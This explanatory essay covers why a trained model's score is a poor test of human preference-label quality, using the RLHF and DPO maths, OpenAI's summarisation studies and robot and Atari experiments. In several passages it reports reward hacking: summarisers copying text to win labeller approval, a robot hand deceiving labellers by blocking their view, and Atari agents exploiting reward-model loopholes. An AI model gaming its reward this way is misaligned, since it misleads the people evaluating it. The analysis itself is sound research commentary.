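# Why a model's performance is a noisy measure of the quality of its human training labels

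## How human labels train a model, and what it means for a label to be good

A label is a person's recorded judgement that developers use to train a model, such as which of two responses is better or what the right answer to a question is. A language model first learns from a very large body of text, and developers then use labels to shape how it behaves. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and developers use their choices to train it further.

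Such labels are expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, puts a smaller contract for them at about $500,000. Deliveries are typically spread over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the data improve the model by week four or five. The buyer is therefore also using the model's score to test the labels. But the score depends on much more than the labels, so a model can score well after training on careless labels or poorly after training on careful ones.

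### One comparison, from labeller to score

Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue. The model writes response A, which is short and correct, and response B, which is longer and contains a mistake. A labeller reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a preference pair.

OpenAI collected choices of this kind for InstructGPT, the model family described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model with an added layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number.

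That number gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. If the reward model gives the two responses the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula gives 0.73 when A scores 2 and B scores 1, and also when A scores 12 and B scores 11, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

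Training adjusts the scores so that the choices in the data become more probable. For each pair, it lowers the loss $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Each label changes the gap in proportion to the probability that the reward model assigned to the other choice, which is 0.27 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a vote for B, which narrows it. If A is the correct choice, a mistaken label therefore changes the gap almost three times as much as a correct one in this example. The gap stays at 1 when about 73 in every 100 labellers choose A, because the two effects then cancel.

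In the next step, the reward model replaces the labeller. The policy, which is the model that users will eventually talk to, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model, since the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from. A setting called β fixes the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for the policy that this procedure would reach at its optimum. Under that formula, the odds of writing A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With the same labels and reward model, a score gap $r_A - r_B$ of 1 therefore multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

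Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned their formula around: if rewards determine the best policy, then a policy also implies a set of rewards. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison, the implied reward of a response is β times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that the starting model gives it. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that trains the policy directly on the labeller's choice:

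$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right).$$

Another family of methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no preferences. A program checks each response against a reference answer or a test, and the human label, if there is one, is the reference answer.

Finally, the developer scores the finished model. OpenAI's main measure for InstructGPT was how often labellers preferred its responses to those of a baseline model, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller who faithfully followed the training instructions on a dangerous request could therefore have produced a label that lowered the final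 score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to use the same labellers for training and evaluation, because the model may have learned their quirks and they will reward it for them.

### Three meanings of label quality

People use "label quality" to mean agreement among labellers, correctness against an intended standard, or usefulness in training a particular model. Strictly, it should mean correctness, which is how well the labels record the judgement the developer wanted to capture. Agreement and usefulness are easier to measure, which may be why people so often use them instead.

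A label can be correct only relative to a standard, and developers do not always state one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that labellers can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have authority as a representative group whose choice settles the matter. If labellers extend the designers' judgement, the designers can write "gold" labels for a sample and count departures from them as errors. If the labels concern facts, labellers should converge on the same answer. Neither check makes sense for community opinion. If 40% of the public finds a joke offensive, a faithful set of labels will split 60 to 40, although the same split on an arithmetic question would indicate errors.

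Correct labels can show low agreement, and labellers who share a blind spot can agree on wrong ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, and the labellers could not see the difference. Adding more labellers would not have helped, because they would have been looking at the same images.

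A label may also be correct and undisputed, yet nearly useless. Everyone prefers a clear paragraph to a string of gibberish. If the reward model already scores the paragraph 6 points higher, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the label a pull of 0.0025, about a hundredth of the pull of a vote for A in the sky example. Lambert notes that a model learns more from comparisons when the responses come from that model or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies. The same labels may therefore be worth more to one buyer than to another. A label can also be useful without being correct. A rule that always picks the longer response will mislabel some pairs, yet it may improve a model whose answers are too short.

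A label can be correct even when the preferred response is wrong. If both responses are wrong, the labeller's job is to pick the less wrong one, and Lambert notes that models can still learn from such pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise treats the noise in a dataset's labels separately from the dataset's size and information content.

### Agreement and error

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labellers make the same choice. For InstructGPT, it was 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Casper and colleagues give a range of 63% to 77% for three well-known projects. These figures somewhat overstate how well labellers agree, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 73% agreement against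 that baseline of 50%.

Chance-corrected measures take the baseline out. Cohen's kappa, the usual one for two labellers, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. For 73% against 50% it comes to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and graded scales. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose that two people each flag 5% of responses as harmful and agree on 92% of all responses. By chance alone they would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Their raw agreement is far higher than that of the people comparing summaries, and there is much less behind it.

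Even a good kappa doesn't show what kind of mistakes remain. Random errors, such as a slip of the hand, are unrelated to the content of the response. Systematic errors follow a pattern, and Lambert lists several that are common in preference data, including favoring long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and whichever response opens better.

The two kinds act differently on a reward model. Take again the pair on which 73% of labellers choose A, and let a tenth of all labels flip at random. A's share falls to 68% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78, but A still comes out ahead, and collecting more labels makes the estimate steadier. Now let the labellers have a liking for length that is worth 1.5 points to the longer response B. The reward model will rank B half a point above A, and more labels from the same people will only confirm it. (How much error of either kind a model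 can absorb is a matter for experiments that flip labels on purpose.)

Inconsistent labellers may skew the labels in one direction as well as adding random error. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and the mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that cancelled out would not have shifted the average so far, though some of the shift could come from the removed labellers holding different views rather than making mistakes. Consistent labellers can also measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers on every retest, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

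### Why the score cannot be divided

The score of a finished model is a joint product. Schematically,

score = f(labels, prompts and responses, amount of data, base model, training settings, seed, evaluation).

The base model is the model before the training being studied, and the seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Everything in the brackets except the labels is a potential confound, because it can change the score and an observer can mistake that change for a difference in label quality. The effects of the ingredients also do not simply add up, since the value of a label may depend on the base model, and the best settings may depend on the amount of data. An observer cannot work out from a single score how much each of the seven causes contributed, however precisely the score is measured.

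Training settings can affect even the reward model, before any policy is trained. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the InstructGPT comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together prevented this and gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. The labels were the same both times, so anyone who judged them by the first reward model would have underestimated their quality.

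The random seed carries no information, so it ought to affect a model's score least. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and spent weeks building better training data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and the model was trained with supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) rather than RLHF.

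Scores also vary between preference-training runs on the same data, though by uneven amounts. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two runs of KTO, a method related to DPO, used the same preference data and starting model but scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions involving four events. Two runs of SimPO, another related method, both scored 57.2% overall. Safety scores can vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Developers take advantage of this variation. Lambert advises running several seeds on the best settings, because a team can benefit from a lucky run. A released model's score may therefore be the best of several runs, which would make it a poor guide to what the data usually produces.

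Evaluation adds noise even when the model stays fixed. Lambert cites figures from the development of the open model Olmo 3, in which the standard deviation between repeated tests was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two equally able models will therefore quite often score two points apart on GPQA. Human scoring has a further problem that repeating the test does not fix. Casper and colleagues observe that human approval is used both to train the reward model and to evaluate the policy, so failures in the two places tend to coincide.

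*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports a good score from labels made without anyone reading the responses. The researchers took pairs of responses from two small models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and always marked the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, agreed with this rule on 80.5% of the pairs, so about one label in five was wrong by that standard. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the rule and to 62.9 with GPT-4o's judgements. The rule works because it is right on average. The gain disappeared in a related experiment that reversed the order of preference, so the direction of the labels mattered, but within this range their accuracy on individual pairs did not show in the average score.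 GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, and neither set of labels came from people. Still, a vendor who sold the rule's output as the work of careful readers would have passed a test based on the trained model's score.

The opposite case, sound labels with a bad result, is harder to establish because one has to rule out bad labels. Another result from the same experiments may be an example. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models in the same family, again preferring the larger model's response, and the trained model ended up worse than it began. They suspect that both responses were far better than anything the 8-billion-parameter model being trained could write, so training it away from the rejected response also pushed it away from good behaviour.

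Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, examined the problem more systematically, on public preference datasets. They trained models on half of the data, ranked the pairs in the other half by how badly those models predicted the preferred response, and found that including the hardest pairs lowered results for all four language models they tested. Wrong labels would also be hard to predict, so they flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset, but the decline remained. Wrong labels could still be part of the cause, because if about half of the flipped labels had been wrong, flipping them all would have left about as many errors as before. Their comparison across model sizes is more persuasive. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. The same labels are wrong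 whatever the model's size, so errors alone do not easily explain why the larger model could use more of the data. A buyer who had tested the whole dataset only on the small model would have underrated labels that the larger one could learn from.

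## OpenAI's summarisation models, 2019–2020: high marks from labellers, low marks from researchers

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise text. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but the researchers thought less highly of them. A year later, a second OpenAI team with several of the same members took much more care over the labelling and got better summaries. The second team also used larger models, a different starting point, a narrower task and a revised training method, so better labels may not be the only reason for the improvement, though they are the obvious one.

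### How OpenAI collected the 2019 labels

The model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. It summarised Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both collections came with human-written "reference" summaries. The Reddit references were the short versions that posters had added, and the news references were the highlights from the news sites.

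Labellers working through the company Scale AI read a text and four summaries and chose the best summary. Their instructions asked for summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and counted it as a fault if a summary included information that was not in the source text. The instructions did not mention copying. The researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons.

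OpenAI collected most of these labels online, meaning people judged the model's latest summaries while it was still training. Scale typically returned a choice within about 30 minutes, and OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times during training. The main models each used 60,000 choices.

This speed made quality control difficult. Scale mixed test questions with known answers into the real work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the test questions used summaries from the original model, so they became easier to spot as the model changed. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

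The task was also hard for careful labellers. One summary might leave out an important point while another got a name wrong, and the labeller had to decide which fault was worse. The researchers themselves found it hard to be consistent. They suggested asking labellers to describe or correct a summary's problems, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

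### Why labellers rewarded copying

A majority of three labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Labellers preferred a copy of the source's first three sentences to the trained model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles. The trained model also copied most of its sentences verbatim from the source, 71% in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble.

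Copying is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found that 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original GPT-2. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and because the copies were accurate, labellers who followed the instructions chose them. The reward model then learned to score copying highly, and the policy copied more. Many of these labels were correct according to the written instructions.

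Labellers preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy does not explain the preference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers saved time with a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." Scale's labellers also did the final evaluation, under the same instructions, so the policy earned high marks for learning their rule.

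The researchers' low opinion is less well documented than the labellers' high one. They regularly rated summaries themselves but felt uneasy about publishing the results, and reported only the accuracy counts. Some of the reference summaries were also bad enough that labellers had good reason to reject them. For one Reddit post about a musician, which the researchers had picked at random, the reference reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeller could reasonably prefer a few sentences copied from the post, even without following a lazy rule.

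The agreement rates suggest that labellers judged summaries by a standard of their own and that their errors were systematic. Two researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller only 38%, where chance would give 25%. Labellers thus agreed with one another more often than with researchers. The order was reversed when the task was to choose the happiest continuation of a story, where labellers agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with one another 38%. One would expect that pattern if labellers shared the researchers' standard but applied it carelessly.

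This reading is tentative because the 38% has a margin of error of five points, and the paper's main text contradicts its table by giving the agreement between researchers and labellers as 46%. The sample also included only summaries from the original model, so it does not show how much the two groups disagreed about the copied summaries that came later.

### What changed in 2020

Nisan Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They first compared many summaries themselves. During paid training, new labellers were shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They could ask questions in a shared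 chat room or during office hours, and OpenAI dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the labellers were about 80 contractors paid by the hour. Scale was still one of the suppliers.

The labelling was only part of what changed:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller training | Written instructions and about 100 examples | Paid training, regular feedback, direct contact with researchers |
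| Question | Best of four summaries | Better of two, with a confidence rating |
| Collection | Continuous, during training | Large batches, between training runs |
| Number of choices | 60,000 per main model | About 65,000 |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point | GPT-2 | GPT-3-style model already trained to imitate reference summaries |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news | Reddit posts only, after filtering |
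| Maximum length | 75 tokens (words or parts of words) | 48 tokens |
| Value network, which predicts rewards during training | Shared with the policy | Separate |

The labels came closer to the researchers' standard. On pairs of summaries from one of the starting models, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

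Labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so only chance-corrected figures can be compared with those from 2019. Cohen's kappa between researchers and labellers rose from about 0.17 to 0.54, while kappa among researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The comparison is rough because the summaries were different, but if the task had just become easier, researchers should also have agreed more with one another. The rise in agreement between researchers and labellers is therefore good evidence that the labels improved, and measuring it does not require training a model.

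The summaries were good too. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate references. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%, but labellers liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write them. Correcting for length lowered its figure to 65%. This model also copied slightly less than it had before it was trained on labels, whereas in 2019 training on labels had made models copy more.

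In *On learning to summarize* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the final marks seemed to come from the same labellers who had supplied the training data. The objection is weaker than it would have been in 2019, because researchers agreed with 73% of the labellers' choices in this evaluation.

Oddly, labellers preferred the 2019 model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries 96% of the time, but the best 2020 model's only about 70% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI had filtered out many poor references by 2020 and the 2019 figure came from majority votes, which exaggerated the lead. (If each labeller independently prefers a summary with a probability of 88%, a majority of three will prefer it 96% of the time.) But anyone who judged the labels by these win rates alone would have chosen the 2019 set.

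### Did better labels improve the summaries?

Many readers attributed the improvement in OpenAI's summarisation models to better data. Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) named the importance of data quality as one of the paper's main lessons. OpenAI partly credited larger models, and its two papers contain evidence for several other causes.

The starting point matters most for copying. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version that began, as the 2020 models did, from a model that could already imitate reference summaries. It copied 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, compared with 71% and 98% for the model without this start, although the labels came from the same supplier under the same instructions. Copying, the most conspicuous fault of the 2019 summaries, therefore largely disappeared without better labelling.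 However, the researchers found only 11 of 30 summaries accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news, and labellers still preferred the copying model by a wide margin.

Larger models may have helped with the rest. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of a reward model trained on the same labels raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is roughly three doublings, which at that rate would add between 5% and 6% with no change in the labels. But size can't explain all of the improvement either, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model did well and is less than twice as large as the 2019 one. The separate value network also raised the policy's reward during training, again without any new labels.

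In the most direct test of label quality, Stiennon and colleagues left out the labellers who agreed least with others, but the reward model did not improve. When they left out choices that labellers had made with low confidence, the model got worse. Neither result shows that quality was unimportant, because both changes also shrank the dataset, and OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest labellers.

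Summaries that no model wrote are better evidence that the labelling changed. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary 97% of the time. The 2020 labellers gave simple copying methods poor marks on Reddit. Model size and training method cannot explain this change, since copying the opening sentences involves no training. Filtering the references and shortening the length limit may explain some of it, but the labellers' standard also seems to have changed.

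On news articles, the 2020 labellers still preferred the opening sentences, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 5.5 for the reference summaries. This time the researchers investigated and agreed with the labellers. In the 20 cases where the opening sentences won by the widest margins, 13 references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The 2019 team had thought the news references were better than the copied sentences. Some of the disagreement in 2019 may therefore have been the researchers' mistake, yet the later labels are considered better by the standard of the researchers' judgement.

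An anecdote also suggests that good labels can produce poor results. The writer Gwern had used OpenAI's 2019 method to train a model on his own taste in music. He commented under nostalgebraist's post that the method had worked badly, but that label quality could hardly have been the problem, since nobody was better placed to judge what he liked. He suspected that the reward model was too small to learn his preferences from the data he had.

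### The runs that would have separated the causes

The two papers don't show how much of the improvement came from the labels, because no two runs differed only in their labels. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asked for the experiments to include the 2019 method, to show what had improved and by how much. Even that comparison would not have isolated the effect of the labels, because the two methods also differed in other ways.

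In a cleaner experiment, the 2020 labellers could have rejudged the summaries for which Ziegler and colleagues had released labels. OpenAI could then have trained the 774-million-parameter model once on the old labels and once on the new ones, with everything else unchanged. It would have had to repeat the comparison with the 6.7-billion-parameter model, since the same labels can help one model more than another.

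The starting model, the length limit and the value network would each need a similar comparison, with the labels held fixed. Online collection is harder to isolate because the labels affect which summaries the model writes next, and so which ones people see. The 2019 paper includes a run in which labellers judged only the original model's summaries, but Scale collected those labels under the same time pressure. The run therefore tested the effect of changing which summaries people judged, but not whether slower work would have improved their choices.

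Each comparison would also have needed several seeds. In 2019, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues thought was probably affected by noise. The judges would have had to come from outside both groups of labellers and not know which model wrote which summary. The training would have taken a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), so three seeds for each of the two sets of labels would have taken about 1,900.

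## Simulated robots trained by a crowd and by a perfect labeller

For a simulated robot, a formula can supply the right answer. OpenAI had to judge its summary labellers against its own researchers because nobody can say for certain which of two summaries is better. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from a crowd with labels from a program that always followed the formula. The crowd's labels produced better policies at first and worse ones by the end.

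### How the crowd and the program labelled

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. Each task has a hand-written reward function that scores the walker's movements at every step. The researchers treated this function as the true reward. A policy's return is the total reward it earns in an episode of 1,000 steps.

All the policies began with the same 10,000 steps of exploration. People then judged pairs of videos in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart. In each round, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs. They could choose either video, call a tie or say they could not tell, and the majority answer became the label. The reward model learned from 100 pairs per round, or 1,000 in all. The last round was at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000 with no new labels.

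The synthetic labeller chose the behaviour with the higher true reward. A third policy for each task, the baseline, learned directly from the true reward. The normalised return of the other policies is their return relative to the baseline's over the same period, so a value of 1 means that the labels worked as well as the true reward.

### Ahead, level and behind

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
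|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison because both labellers judged identical pairs, and the robots trained on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks. Over the first 190,000 steps, the two sets of robots performed almost equally well. After the last round, the crowd-trained robots did worse, especially at standing. Which labeller seemed better therefore depended on when training stopped.

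The early lead is the less certain result because the paper gives only averages over ten seeds for the first round, with no measure of their spread. The 1.01 for running probably means that the crowd's policy matched a poor runner, since the comparison policy had also had little training by then and running takes longer to learn than standing.

The late gap is more certain, because the standard deviations are 0.05 or less and the gap on standing is 0.35. However, the ten runs used random halves of the same 200 pairs in each round, so their spread does not measure how much another crowd would have changed the result.

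The true reward is also an imperfect measure of how well a robot does the task described. The researchers' own example of a robot that learned to walk from the crowd's labels was running, because both its feet left the ground.

### Why different labels can train similar policies

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the synthetic one on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running, yet running showed the smallest difference in returns. Some of the mismatches were ties rather than opposite choices. The synthetic labeller never called a tie, whereas the crowd called some on every task and had only a weak preference on most pairs.

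A tie can be closer to the truth than a firm choice. Suppose two clips of aimless flailing earn 10.0 and 10.1 points. The synthetic labeller picks the second as firmly as if it had earned 100. If the reward model scores the clips equally, that label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and leaves the scores unchanged. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these weaker preferences gave the crowd its early advantage. They could have tested this with a synthetic labeller that called near-equal pairs ties.

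A policy can also do well when its reward model gets some close comparisons wrong. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In Q\*bert, where the player covers tiles, the reward model trained on human labels could not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a 1.7-second clip, but its predictions followed the real score well over 1,000 steps. In the driving game Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value even with perfect labels, because very similar clips often differed by a single point. The reward model still learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent outplayed the human expert.

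*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a similar result from a study in which eight people rated simulated behaviour. They often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar returns, but policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings.

Some human labels differ from the true reward because people judge by a different standard, not because they are careless. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots while the screen showed each clip's true reward. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other robot's movement looked clumsy or indirect.

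Labellers who apply a standard different from the true reward can train a better policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues told labellers to prefer clips in which the simulated Ant robot was standing upright. The resulting policy earned more true reward than policies trained on synthetic labels. The result with human labels came from a single run, but a plausible explanation is that staying upright helps a robot learn to move.

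### Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed

Buyers often treat agreement as a sign of good labels and discard the rest. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the first round by training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 with the lowest:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
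| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Low-agreement pairs gave the worst results on every task, so agreement carried some information. But selecting high-agreement pairs worsened results on two tasks, and the small gain on running was within a standard deviation.

One likely reason is that agreement depends on the pair as well as on the people. Fifty people will agree when one walker is upright and the other is on its back, but a reward model trained only on such pairs learns little about the cases in between. The majority vote had also removed much of the random error. If each of 50 people has a 60% chance of picking the better video, the majority picks it about 90% of the time. Filtering out pairs with such poor agreement would therefore throw away many correct labels.

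However, the test was weak. The crowd could not label 27 of the 200 pairs, so the "highest" and "lowest" groups had 27 pairs in common. Only about 30 pairs reached even moderate agreement. With one labeller per pair, as in much commercial work, a filter would have more random error to remove.

### Why the crowd fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues argue that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour approaches the target. Almost anyone can tell a standing walker from a fallen one, but two competent walkers may differ only in the angle of the body. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats such ambiguous pairs as a main obstacle to learning from preferences.

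In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) directly measured how hard it is for people to compare similar robots. Five people watched a four-legged robot in a target posture, then chose which of two other robots matched it more closely. They always chose when the difference was large, but answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time when the two were almost equally close. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, so much of the harm from close pairs may come from making people choose.

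This explanation does not fit all of the Apple results. Agreement in the crowd rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, and the researchers write that the rise suggests an easier task. Walking fits the explanation best, since the crowd's labels matched the synthetic ones less often in the last two rounds. Standing had by far the largest shortfall, even though people agreed more and called fewer ties, and their labels matched the synthetic ones slightly more often towards the end. Each pair received 50 votes, so individual mistakes should mostly have cancelled out, and any harmful errors that remained were probably shared by many people.

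The crowd and the synthetic labeller also came to judge different videos, which confounds the late scores. After the first round, each policy moved differently and so produced different videos for labelling. The method also selected the pairs of videos on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most, and these depended on earlier labels. A small early difference could therefore have grown by the tenth round without any decline in the crowd's judgement.

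Metcalf and colleagues could have separated these causes by training a second policy on synthetic labels for the same pairs in every round. They already had those labels, because they had assigned one to every pair the crowd judged to measure how often the crowd's labels matched the synthetic ones. However, they report such a comparison only for the first round.

The long stretch without labels also matters, because for the last 310,000 steps the walkers could discover movements that nobody had judged. Ibarz and colleagues showed the risk by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. In three games, including Hero, the new agents found loopholes and scored far worse than the originals, although the labels and the reward model were the same. Both of Apple's labellers stopped at step 190,000, so stopping cannot by itself explain the gap between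 them. But the final scores partly measure how well each reward model extrapolated, and a few more rounds of labelling might have narrowed the gap.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used fixed recordings of simulated robots, so the labels did not affect the behaviour that was recorded. The researchers compared training on crowd labels with training on synthetic labels, using the same crowd labels in every comparison and averaging scores over nine sets of recordings. With one training algorithm, the average score was 73.3 for crowd labels and 73.7 for synthetic labels. With a second algorithm, it was 51.9 for crowd labels and 74.8 for synthetic labels. When the researchers kept the second algorithm but changed the design of the reward model, it was 71.8 for crowd labels and 63.3 for synthetic labels.

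### Four causes of a bad score in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues had already described how to diagnose a poor result. If the labels are perfect, either the reward model has failed to fit them or the agent has failed to earn the predicted reward. With human labels, the labeller may also have made mistakes or wanted something other than a high score. The researchers compared predicted reward with true reward to check the fit, and made the synthetic labeller err at set rates to measure the effect of mistakes.

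The human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated errors at those rates had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must explore for a long time between rewards. Most pairs of clips in such a game contain no points. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs differ in points and the other 950 are ties. If mistakes turn 5% of the ties into preferences, they create about 48 false preferences, nearly as many as the real ones.

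Labelling mistakes caused some of the problems in Montezuma's Revenge, but the labeller also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More careful labelling by the same standard would not have prevented either behaviour. Each human-labelled condition had only one run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

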